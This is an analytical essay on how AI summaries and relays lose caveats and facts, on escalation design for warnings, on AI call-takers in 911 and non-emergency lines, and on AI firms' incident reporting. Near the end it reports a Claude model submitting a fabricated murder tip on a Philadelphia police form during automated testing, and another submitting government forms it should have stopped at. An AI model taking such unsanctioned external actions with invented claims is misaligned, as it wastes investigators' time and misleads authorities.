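Summaries tend to be less reliable about why something happened than about what happened. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports* describes a test of Google's Gemma-2 on 10,063 reports from a Swiss national database. Researchers checked its output for 100 reports by hand. The model was 92% accurate in extracting the event, 84% for the cause and 72% for contributing factors, where it sometimes misread the report or hallucinated.

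An incident report usually states the event outright. A nurse might write that a patient got twice the intended dose and mention in passing that two colleagues were off sick. Whether the staff shortage contributed is a judgement, and asking a model to list contributing factors may lead it to make that judgement even if the nurse didn't. According to a summary of an article in The Register, Anthropic engineer Alex Palcuie had a similar complaint about his company's model Claude, whose incident reports he found readable but shallow.

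Summaries also easily lose caveats, because they have to leave something out and a sentence still reads well without its qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee measured this by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the research papers or abstracts they summarised. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people without saying how many, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did, first with a simple request and then with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

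| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Three of these four models did worse when asked for accuracy, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. They also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

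The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with", which would mislead few readers when the finding is well established. All the models in the table are also out of date. But the newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones, so a service that upgrades its model should retest on its own records rather than assume the new model is better.

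Nobody has repeated the experiment with incident records, where a change of tense could matter more. A summary that changes "The footbridge gate was locked at 04:00" to "The footbridge gate is locked" replaces a statement that stays true with one that may be false ten minutes later. Turning findings into advice could be just as serious. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for certain heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary stated that the diet "should be considered". In a hazard summary, the same change would give the operator a recommendation that nobody had made.

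People also drop caveats. One of Golchini and colleagues' reviewers noticed that both the AI and the doctor had recorded a clot in a vein of a patient's brain. Doctors had suspected a clot at first, but the final scan didn't show one. Reporting a suspicion as a diagnosis does more harm when someone else summarises the summary, because the caveat is no longer there for them to include.

### What editing achieves

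Most organisations that use these drafts have a person correct them. In the second part of the Google study, 15 analysts wrote summaries of cases they hadn't seen, about half from a blank page and half by editing an AI draft. They changed a median of 27% of the draft. They found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. Editing averaged 250 seconds and writing from scratch 310, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .208). Both times include reading the ticket, which an analyst who had just investigated the case wouldn't need to do.

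Two other analysts then compared the 75 edited summaries with the original human ones. In 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited version 77% of the time and the original 11%, and rated the rest about equal. Before editing, the drafts had done worse than the human summaries.

The comparison does not show that the AI draft caused all of the improvement. Analysts wrote the originals while closing real cases, perhaps with another alert waiting, while the paid participants who produced the edited versions had a written list of what a good summary contains. A second careful writer might have improved on the originals without any AI. Kramer and colleagues could have checked this, because their participants also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions, but the raters compared the edited versions only with the originals. The analysts who did the editing were also less impressed.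 Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought that editing a draft led to better summaries, five thought that starting from scratch did, and three saw no difference.

Three hospitals in Taiwan have tried editing on a much larger scale. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they began using Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft nurses' handoff documents in October 2024. The software collects each patient's records and uses a separate prompt for each section. The nurse must then review, correct and confirm the draft. Average completion times fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes per patient to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. After adjustment, the saving was about 63 seconds. The study had no comparison hospitals and only one month of earlier data, but the saving is large enough to be plausible.

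The study provides much less information about errors. Nurses revised between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, but Chen and colleagues don't report what the nurses changed. A nurse may have corrected a dose, added something she had seen at the bedside or just improved the wording. If she confirmed a draft unchanged, it may have needed no changes, or she may have only skimmed it. The researchers plan to compare the drafts with the final versions, which would help identify errors.

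Some of their figures also look wrong. At Shuang Ho Hospital, the numbers of revised drafts in October and November are identical on all three shifts, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The model's time is about 13% of the total in every hospital, shift and month, which suggests someone divided up the total by formula instead of timing the model and the nurse separately.

An editor can restore a missing fact only if she knows it. The radiology prompt in the Taiwanese system instructs the model to report findings from the past 24 hours, or to write "No radiology reports available" if there are none. If the model follows that instruction, the handoff document for a patient whose scan showed a blood clot 30 hours ago will contain that line. A nurse who looked after him yesterday would probably notice the omission, but one who has just come back from holiday might not. The model could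 just as easily write "No radiology reports in the past 24 hours", which would let her know to check for older reports.

### Should the people involved write the report themselves?

Some objections to AI-written reports would remain even if the models stopped making mistakes. In Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein argues that people come to understand an incident by writing about it. An engineer may feel sure she knows why a system failed until she tries to explain it and finds that her explanation doesn't fit the evidence. If a model writes the report, she may never notice her mistake.

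Hochstein also thinks that errors in these reports are unusually hard to catch. Faulty code may fail a test, and a wrong diagnosis won't fix an outage, but a wrong report causes no immediate trouble. Its readers mostly don't know the details, so a plausible account will convince them. He doubts that people who use a model to save effort will check its work carefully. The model also won't interview the people who were there.

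One of the Google analysts made a more practical version of the argument, saying that writing the summary forced them to check that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed up its leads. It also made the case easier to remember months later. An analyst who instead accepts a fluent AI draft might close a case without noticing that nobody had checked a second compromised machine.

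There is fairly good evidence that drafts save effort. The Google analysts more often found editing easier than harder, and saving a minute per patient adds up when three hospitals produce over 100,000 handoff documents a month. Much of this writing is routine. A nurse probably learns little about a patient by copying laboratory results from one system into another, and an analyst learns little from describing the tenth coin-mining alert of the month. Hochstein himself does not object to using language models to gather material for a report.

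His argument seems strongest for serious or puzzling incidents, where the report is mainly meant to work out the cause. It is much weaker for routine handoffs. It has not been tested directly, since neither Kramer and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured what the writers understood or remembered afterwards. A service could test it by having some analysts write their summaries and others edit drafts, then asking both groups a week later what caused each incident and what remained unknown.

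Until someone does, a sensible compromise for serious incidents is for the model to assemble the timeline and the investigator to write the cause and the open questions before she sees any AI-written explanation. She would still avoid most of the tedious work, and if the model later generated an explanation with a different cause, she could compare it with her own account.

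## What happens when a warning is passed on several times

A summary is often summarized again. For example, software condenses a 911 call, a dispatcher reads the result to a paramedic, and the paramedic tells the hospital what to expect. Facts can be lost at each step, and a person who never received a fact usually can't restore it.

If every relay keeps a share r of the facts it receives, the share left after n relays is

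share left = r^n.

| Kept at each relay | After one relay | After three | After five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |

If each relay of a warning keeps 95% of the facts it receives, five relays in a row lose nearly a quarter of the original ones. A service that tested only one relay would probably be satisfied with the 95% result.

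The formula assumes that every fact is equally likely to disappear, which is rarely true. Suppose that nine-tenths of the facts in a warning always survive, while the other tenth, the caveats, each have a 50% chance of surviving each relay. The first relay still keeps 95% of the facts. After five relays, just over 90% of the facts remain, much better than the 77% in the table, but only 3% of the caveats do. The overall survival rate can therefore be high even when nearly all the facts of one kind are lost.

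### When people pass on the message

*Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* (Pothier et al., 2005) followed information about 12 simulated patients through five successive handoffs. When the nurses relied on memory, they had lost all of it after three handoffs. When they took notes, they kept 31% after five, or about 79% retained per handoff. When they used a printed sheet alongside the conversation, they lost very little. This was a small pilot with simulated patients, but the difference was large, because the sheet kept the same text at each handoff and nobody had to reconstruct it.

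*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how a message about a hazard passed along longer chains. The researchers ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analysed up to the first ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

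In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next position and three reached the end, all three distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end, so two of the five pieces in the final message had not been in the first. Across all the chains, the losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about 20% per step.

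The message also became more alarming. Statements that triclosan was dangerous faded more slowly than statements that it was safe. The fitted curves imply that by the tenth position about 24% of the alarming statements remained, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. But when the researchers sorted the information by subject, such as side effects or products containing triclosan, they found no significant difference in how quickly it disappeared. A service that tests its own relays could easily miss a drift like this if it sorted lost facts only by topic, so it should also check whether each lost fact made the hazard look more or less serious.

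These volunteers were asked only to discuss triclosan, and nothing depended on their accuracy, so professionals would presumably lose less detail. The drift towards alarm may not be universal either. People tended to adjust the message to fit their existing views, and these participants were, on average, already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics. In the study's simulations, groups with little initial concern made the message less alarming. Operators who have had three false alarms in a week might likewise play down a real warning.

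Experiments with games support this worry. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players facing a possible simulated disaster could signal to their neighbours that they were safe or in danger. Safe signals spread faster than warnings, even when the danger was real. A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that false safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round, but fewer in later rounds. Experience seems to matter a lot, and people who have never seen a particular hazard may be the most likely to pass on reassurance.

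### When language models retell it

Early language models shared some human biases. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier experiments on people. In five tests, it favoured threats, negative events, social information, and details that fitted gender stereotypes or contradicted basic biology. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias*, that a bias towards threats could be useful in an AI system that warns climbers about storms, but not in one that summarises the news.

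That model is long obsolete, so the result is now mainly a reason to test newer models. A system with this bias might reliably pass on a report that the river is rising but drop a later one that the bank is dry. An operator also can't judge a message's accuracy by whether it still sounds urgent. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, the emotions in the retellings stayed fairly stable even as the content changed.

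*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer chains, in which small models translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 rounds, a small car had received it.

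The figure of 50,000 stayed the same throughout the chain, but the currency, what it measured and the party it concerned all changed. A check for the number alone would have passed every version.

The distortion was much slower through French than through Thai. It was fastest in the most complex chain, which mixed five languages, including English, and two models. After ten rounds, software that compared that chain's text with the original, statement by statement, rated its factual accuracy at only about 5%. Two measures limited the distortion in tests on 30 news articles. One was a very low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At that setting, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. The other was a strict prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail.

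Flood warnings are not translated 100 times in practice, and these models had only seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading models. But emergency centres do want AI to translate calls, and a warning received in one language and issued in another has already gone through two translation steps.

### Chains of AI agents

Many newer systems divide work among AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps and often use other software. One agent might search the logs, a second write up the findings, and a third brief the operator. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested how well such a chain preserves facts. Each message contained 12 invented facts about an incident response, a software migration or a delivery operation. Six agents in turn rewrote the whole message, each working from the previous agent's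 version.

A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97% of the facts after six relays in every format. It kept all of them in ordinary prose when instructed to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%. The table compares the smaller model's results in three formats with the simple formula's predictions from the first relay.

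| Format used by the small model | Kept after one relay | Kept after six | Formula's prediction for six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose with the "verbatim" instruction | 96% | 82% | 79% |
| JSON with a fixed set of fields | 80% | 75% | 26% |
| List of labels and values | 77% | 62% | 20% |

The formula works well for prose but fails badly for the other two. The small model lost many facts when it first converted prose into JSON, a standard format for structured data, but copied the finished JSON quite reliably. Designers therefore have to test the whole chain, because testing one relay can give a very misleading estimate of how the chain will perform.

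Reliable copying also preserves mistakes. In another test with the small model, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third relay. The wrong name was still there after the sixth relay in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in chains without the change. The error did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts. Nothing else in the message contradicted the wrong name, so the later agents had no way to correct it.

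Zeng's agents had room to repeat everything, but real summaries are usually too short for that. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, shows that choosing what to keep is much harder than copying. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent given a correct 300-character statement of the rules nearly always did well, so a note of that length could hold everything a player needed.

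Liu had a single agent play a game eight times, remembering every round, and compared it with a chain of eight agents that each played once. Each agent in the chain received a 300-character note from the one before and wrote a new one for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth round, the chain had typically reached the level the single agent reached after about four rounds. With the worst-affected model, it had reached only the level the single agent reached after two and a half.

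The most useful comparison let the writer consult the full record of every earlier round and changed nothing else, so the next agent still received 300 characters. On the ten games where each model lost most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, the two strongest models, and 40% for a weaker model. Most of the strong models' loss on these games therefore came from summarising earlier summaries, and less from the length limit.

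In the ordinary chains, these two models carried a correct fact into the next note 87% to 89% of the time. They supplied a missing fact only about 15% of the time and corrected a wrong one 16% to 20% of the time.

Liu's explanation is that writers leave out observations whose importance they can't yet see. Similarly, one nurse on a hospital ward might notice that a patient is slow to answer, the next that he has barely eaten, and a third that he is passing less urine. Each observation may seem too minor to include in a short note. A fourth nurse who has only the latest note could miss a developing infection that the full record would reveal.

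Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more elaborate instructions, either to revise the inherited note or to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, made little difference. Longer notes did help. On the model's ten worst games, the average score rose from 1.65 out of 5 with 300 characters to 3.83 with 1,500. A 300-character note written from the full record scored nearly as high, at 3.47.

These are artificial games, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work. The two studies' findings are compatible. Strong models can now copy a short message through several relays almost perfectly, so facts no longer inevitably decay with each retelling in that task. However, the models still can't recover evidence that an earlier writer thought unimportant and left out.

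### Keeping one reading intact

Problems can arise when even a single number is passed on several times. In an invented continuation of the river warning example, three people or systems restate the upstream gauge reading before it reaches the campsite manager.

| Version | Wording | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original log | Upstream gauge 3.10 m at 02:10, up 0.60 m in an hour | |
| First restatement | Upstream gauge about 3 m at 02:10 and rising | Exact level and rate of rise lost |
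| Second restatement | River about 3 m and rising | Gauge and time lost |
| Third restatement | River at the campsite is 3 m | Trend lost, location now false |

**Critical values should be quoted unchanged.** If the flood plan calls for an evacuation when the upstream gauge reaches 3.05 m, rounding a reading of 3.10 m to "about 3 m" puts it below the threshold. Ordinary code should copy the number together with its unit, place, time and rate of change, because a number on its own can get attached to the wrong thing, as happened in the lorry story.

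Relative dates and times need the same care. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a task set on Thursday 30 November 2023 with a deadline of "next Friday", meaning 8 December. One agent wrongly converted this to 1 December and passed on only that date, which a second agent used. A single agent that still had the original wording got the date right. A relay should keep the original phrase and the date someone used it, even if it adds its own interpretation.

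**Each restatement of a warning should include the original record.** The first restatement reduced "up 0.60 m in an hour" to "rising". A manager who can open the log line can recover the rate and see that she may have very little time. If software writes the later summaries, it should write each one from the log, as in Liu's more successful chains, so that it can restore details the previous summary left out.

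The objection to passing on the full record is that long records are hard to use. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this problem mathematically but does not measure it. In the model, an agent makes more errors as the text it reads gets longer, but it may also make errors because a summary leaves something out. Starting from the summary is better only if it prevents more errors from length than it causes through omission. Human readers face much the same trade-off, so the full record should be attached or linked beneath a short message, and nobody should have to read it all before acting.

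Limiting the number of restatements helps preserve the details of a warning. The second restatement left out the name of the gauge, which allowed the third to give the wrong location for the reading. Neither error would have happened if the control room had sent its message directly to the manager. If each restatement had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, cutting the number of restatements from three to one would raise the chance of that detail surviving from 73% to 90%.

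People in the middle of a chain may still have useful information to add. The duty officer might know that clearing the campsite takes 75 minutes, which isn't in the gauge log. She can forward the original message to the manager unchanged and add a line under her own name.

**The last reader needs a way to question the first source.** Suppose the gauge showed 3.70 m and someone in the control room typed 3.10. Copying the value exactly would preserve the mistake, attaching the log would appear to confirm it, and passing the message through fewer people would only deliver it sooner. The manager, who can see that the river is higher than reported, needs the control room's phone number to ask someone there to check the gauge again.

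Questioning the previous person in the chain is a poor substitute for a direct line to the control room. Participants in the triclosan experiment talked face to face, with no time limit, and could ask anything. They still lost most of the information, partly because everyone after the second person was questioning someone who had never read the articles. Dozens of people calling one control room during a flood could overload it, so the direct line should go first to those who have to act on the reading.

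## Sending the warning to someone who can act

The river message gives the duty officer until 03:00 to decide whether to clear the campsite. If she has left her phone in the car, no one will make that decision. Before the flood season, the county therefore has to settle who gets a warning, what that person is allowed to do about it, and what the software should do if no one replies.

### From the first recipient to the last resort

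The warning should go first to someone on duty who can act quickly and knows enough to judge it. Software should find that person through the current roster, because a stored name may belong to someone who has left. It should also make one person responsible, because if twelve people get the same email, each may assume that another is dealing with it.

The person who receives the warning also needs the authority to act on it. If a duty officer can only recommend an evacuation, she will have to find someone who can order one, when the software could have called that person first. Staff need to know what authority they have, too. After the San Diego County Sheriff's Office put AI on its non-emergency line in March 2026, some dispatchers worried that they needed the system's permission to send a deputy, Police1 reported. The captain in charge admitted that his agency could have explained the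 system to them better.

A delivery receipt shows only that a message reached a phone. The software should keep contacting people until one of them accepts responsibility, perhaps by pressing a button marked "I am dealing with this". That person should also repeat the message back, to confirm that they have understood it.

How long to wait for each person depends on the time left before a decision is due:

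wait per person = (time until the decision is due − time kept for the last resort) / number of people to try.

The river message goes out at 02:27, which leaves 33 minutes. If the county keeps 13 minutes for the last resort and has four people to try, each gets five minutes.

The people on the list should not all depend on the same phone network. If each of the four has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the others, there is only a 0.16% chance that nobody answers in that time. But a storm that knocks out the mobile network could cut off all four, so at least one should be reachable by radio or landline.

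If nobody answers, someone who is certain to be awake needs permission to decide. For the campsite, that could be the supervisor in the control room.

| Time | Person called | What the person may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:27 | Duty officer | Order the campsite cleared |
| 02:32 | Deputy duty officer | The same |
| 02:37 | Neighbouring county's duty officer, by landline | The same, under a written agreement |
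| 02:42 | Head of emergency planning | The same |
| 02:47 | Control-room supervisor, by radio | Decide by 03:00 under a written rule |

The software should keep calling the earlier people while it tries the later ones. Once someone accepts, it has to tell the rest who is in charge, or two officers may give the campers different instructions. The supervisor comes last only because he has other emergencies to manage and knows less about the river. If there were five minutes left instead of 33, the software should call him first.

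Slow hazards need a separate deadline. The town gauge that failed during the flood is itself a hazard, because forecasts will be less reliable until someone repairs it. If more heavy rain is due on Sunday, the gauge needs to be working before then.

| Time | Person contacted | When the software escalates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 09:00 | Maintenance engineer, by repair order | Nobody has accepted the job by 13:00 |
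| Monday 13:00 | Workshop supervisor, who can reassign it | Nobody has accepted it by Tuesday 09:00 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Forecasting manager, by phone, who can borrow a portable gauge | The gauge is still broken on Thursday at 09:00, even if someone has accepted the job |
| Thursday 09:00 | Head of service, who can pay a contractor | The gauge is still broken on Saturday at 18:00 |
| Saturday 18:00 | Duty officer | Last resort: a warden reads the depth board every hour from Sunday |

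An engineer may accept the job on Monday and then wait two weeks for a part. A system that tracked only acceptance would show the problem as under control until the rain arrived. When a hazard is minutes away, people can see whether the person who accepted the job is acting, but they easily lose track when it is a week away.

### A narrow exception in New Orleans

Emergency phone lines are now trying out a different kind of routing, in which AI decides whether a caller reaches a person at all. New Orleans probably has the most cautious version. *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out its rules. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, published the page to rebut a newspaper story that software was taking over from its staff.

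The AI answers only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that the centre has already logged. It names the location and asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Anyone who answers with something other than "yes", in any language, goes back into the queue for an operator. The AI tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information but can otherwise hang up.

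The rule addresses the problem of heavy call volume and too few operators. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, said in WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handled some 911 calls* that a single crash typically brings 20 or more calls. Carbyne, which supplies the software, quotes him as saying roughly a third of his call-taking posts were unfilled. Since the AI steps in only when no operator is free, it is fair to compare it with waiting in a queue, possibly behind 15 other callers who have seen the same crash.

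The only evidence that the AI works comes from the agency, OPCD. According to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, OPCD says the AI handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash and saves each dispatcher about an hour a day. A spokesman said staff had audited every AI call during the trial and that "100 percent were processed properly", but the agency did not define "properly".

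Even if auditors check n calls and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 calls without a mistake, it could be 1%. Fasold told WWL that callers reach a human 90% of the time, and Carbyne says the centre gets more than a thousand emergency calls a day. The AI may therefore take around 100 calls a day, and a 1% error rate would mean about one mistake a day.

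The most worrying mistake would be hard to find in the recordings, because the call would have followed every rule. A passer-by who has noticed a child in the back of one of the cars may confirm that he is calling about the crash, hear that the centre knows about it, and hang up, assuming that it knows about the child too. A man having a heart attack near the crash is less likely to be missed, because he would presumably say that he was calling about something else, and the system would return him to the queue.

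### Trigger words in Arkansas

Fasold is much less worried about AI on the city's 311 line for non-emergencies. He said in Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) that a mistake there would be an inconvenience, while a mistake on 911 could kill someone. That assumes callers choose the right number, but in Spokane, Washington, about 54% of people who call Crime Check, a line that also takes non-emergency reports, are dealing with an emergency, according to The Spokesman-Review. A call centre with callers like these has to expect regular transfers to a dispatcher.

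In September 2026, Jonesboro Right Now reported that police in Jonesboro, Arkansas, were starting a two-day test of an AI call-taker named Lezle. Lezle asks for the caller's name and phone number, then asks about the problem. It can transfer the caller to another office, text a link to a form, or enter the details so that dispatchers can send an officer. Police said live dispatchers would monitor Lezle at all times and could take over any call.

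Certain words send the caller straight to a dispatcher. In KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026), the regional 911 centre's training coordinator gave "fire" as an example. Taylor, in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, adds "emergency" and "breathing", citing a report by the local station K8 News. Taylor also describes an early error in which Lezle told some people who rang about car crashes to file a report online, although the county's policy is to send an officer to every crash.

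Lezle seems to have correctly classified these calls as crash reports, since it directed the callers to the crash form, but that was the wrong place to send them. Adding "crash" to the list of trigger words would help in this case, but someone who says "my husband won't wake up" would still use none of the three words Taylor lists. Dispatchers report such errors to administrators, who fix them or send them to the programmer. This is sensible as long as somebody notices the error before a caller gets hurt.

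The county's main performance figure doesn't measure whether callers were sent to the right place. K8 News reported that Lezle had cut dispatchers' call load by 56% in 30 days, taking close to 5,000 calls and handling over half of them alone. A crash caller whom Lezle wrongly sent to a website would count towards that reduction, so the figure would improve if the system turned away more people who needed help. A better test would be to have experienced staff review a random sample of the calls that never reached a dispatcher and judge where each should have gone.

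Other centres transfer callers to a person in different ways. In Salem, Oregon, callers can say "dispatcher" three times, and the sound of a gunshot also triggers a transfer, according to OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). A frightened caller is unlikely to know the "dispatcher" rule, so it can't be the main safeguard. In Florida, a caller reporting a minor car accident mentioned chest pains, and the AI moved the call to 911. Police1 reported this account from the sheriff, whose office runs the system. One success is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many similar calls the system missed.

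San Diego County's system transfers a caller to the 911 operators whenever it has low confidence about what to do. This rule is safer than relying on trigger words alone, but it would not necessarily have caught the error in Arkansas, because software can have high confidence in the wrong destination. Staff tested the system for six months before leaving it on all day. They started with recordings, then used it on live calls for five minutes at a time, gradually increasing to a few hours.

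The systems differ most in what happens to a call that nobody planned for.

| System | Where an unexpected call goes | Main performance claim | Source of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Orleans | To a person, through the 911 queue | All audited calls handled properly | The agency |
| Craighead County | It may stay with the AI, unless a trigger word or a dispatcher intervenes | Dispatchers' call load down 56% | K8 News, with no independent evaluation |
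| San Diego County | To a 911 operator, if the AI is unsure | Non-emergency waits cut by half | The captain in charge |
| Seattle | To the dispatcher, who has already answered | 32% more transfers to a nurse line | The fire department |

New Orleans lists the calls that its AI may handle and sends all others to people. Craighead County instead uses trigger words to identify the calls that its AI must transfer. The New Orleans approach is much safer because nobody can list every way of describing an emergency. It also saves less work, so it suits 911 better than a line where many callers ask about warrants or records requests.

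### Where Seattle's calls go next

Seattle's dispatchers answer every medical call themselves, and the AI only suggests which callers could go to a nurse. The dispatcher formally has full authority over that decision, but sending a caller to a nurse also moves them into a different system with weaker rules.

Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the nurses work in Texas for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. AMR normally faces penalties if its ambulances arrive late. In 2022 the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses and stopped tracking how long they took. "They are now out of our system," the fire chief told a council committee, Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD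 over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*.

Pamela Hogan, who waited more than ten hours for an ambulance that year, called 911 back several times. Her case predates the AI prompts, but the same exemption still applies when dispatchers transfer a caller after a prompt. Nurses have no deadline for getting an ambulance to the patient, and the city has no record that would show a long wait. A second call from the same patient should return her to a dispatcher and restart the timing of the response, because she is reporting that the first plan has failed.

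The council committee's chair wants the city to track these waits and perhaps set time limits. Some other cities with nurse lines already do both. AMR would have to agree to the changes, because it signed a new five-year contract last year. The University of Washington is evaluating the AI program, but officials gave the committee few details.

In all these settings, the software sends its warning to someone whose job is to respond. But some of the most serious warnings start inside an AI company, where staff have to decide whether to tell anyone outside.

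### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, and the company had banned the account after staff reviewed them. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided not to contact the police.

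OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer users to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had found no planning that met this standard, and argued that referring people to the police too readily can do harm. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

The detector and the first review both worked in this case, but the people with the authority to pass the warning on did not do so. Banning the account may have made matters worse by making the case seem closed. The ban protected OpenAI's service from misuse, but it did nothing about the danger to people in Tumbler Ridge, and the company lost track of the user. The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the attacker's name.

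Later that month, OpenAI wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence about its new rules. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in the conversations before they refer someone. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI said it would have referred the June 2025 account under these rules, but this is its own assessment, made after it knew the outcome.

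It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. They might have filed OpenAI's report and done nothing more. But they could also have combined it with what they already knew about the household, which nobody at OpenAI could do. An officer who has been to the house may take seriously a conversation that a reviewer would read as fantasy.

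### Late notice to Australia

A company may also have to warn an authority about an incident in the authority's own systems. A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI held the information for between 10 and 40 days, depending on the day in August. Some delay is reasonable because investigators may need to rule out a false alarm and work out which agency to call, but they don't need to finish the investigation before sending a warning. If OpenAI had told the government what it knew and what was still uncertain, the government could have protected the portal and searched its own logs while OpenAI kept investigating.

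### An invented witness in Philadelphia

AI systems can also fail by reporting hazards that don't exist. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It falsely reported seeing a person who matched the description near the street named on the page.

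Anthropic confirmed this in its own report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model was making up and performing sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a Claude model filled in forms on a government website and submitted them when it should have stopped first.

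The tip went to a spam folder and never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reported that Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The company in the Medicare case lost time at a different stage.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
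| Event | 18 June | 18 July |
| Company knew | August | 28 September |
| Authority told | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days before the company knew | 44 to 74 | 72 |
| Days from knowing to telling | 10 to 40 | 9 |

If companies had been required to notify the authority within three days of discovering an incident, Australia would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner, but Philadelphia only six days sooner. Anthropic mostly needed to find the submission sooner, for instance by having software list every form its models send during a test. It has since ended the automated testing process and added another check for future tests.

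The false tip came from a model completing an exercise on a page that happened to belong to the police. Nobody at Anthropic had judged that a crime had taken place, and nothing suggests that the model had either. A stricter threshold for reporting suspicious users would therefore have made no difference, so the incident is not a warning against AI companies reporting too much.

A public tip form reveals little about the sender. The police pointed out in Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* that "a tip is a lead to assess — not an established fact". But assessing a tip takes a detective's time, and a tip that seems to come from a witness deserves more of that time than one from a program. AI software that sends a message to an authority should identify itself as AI and name a person who can answer questions about the message.

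### How sure should a company be before it calls the police?

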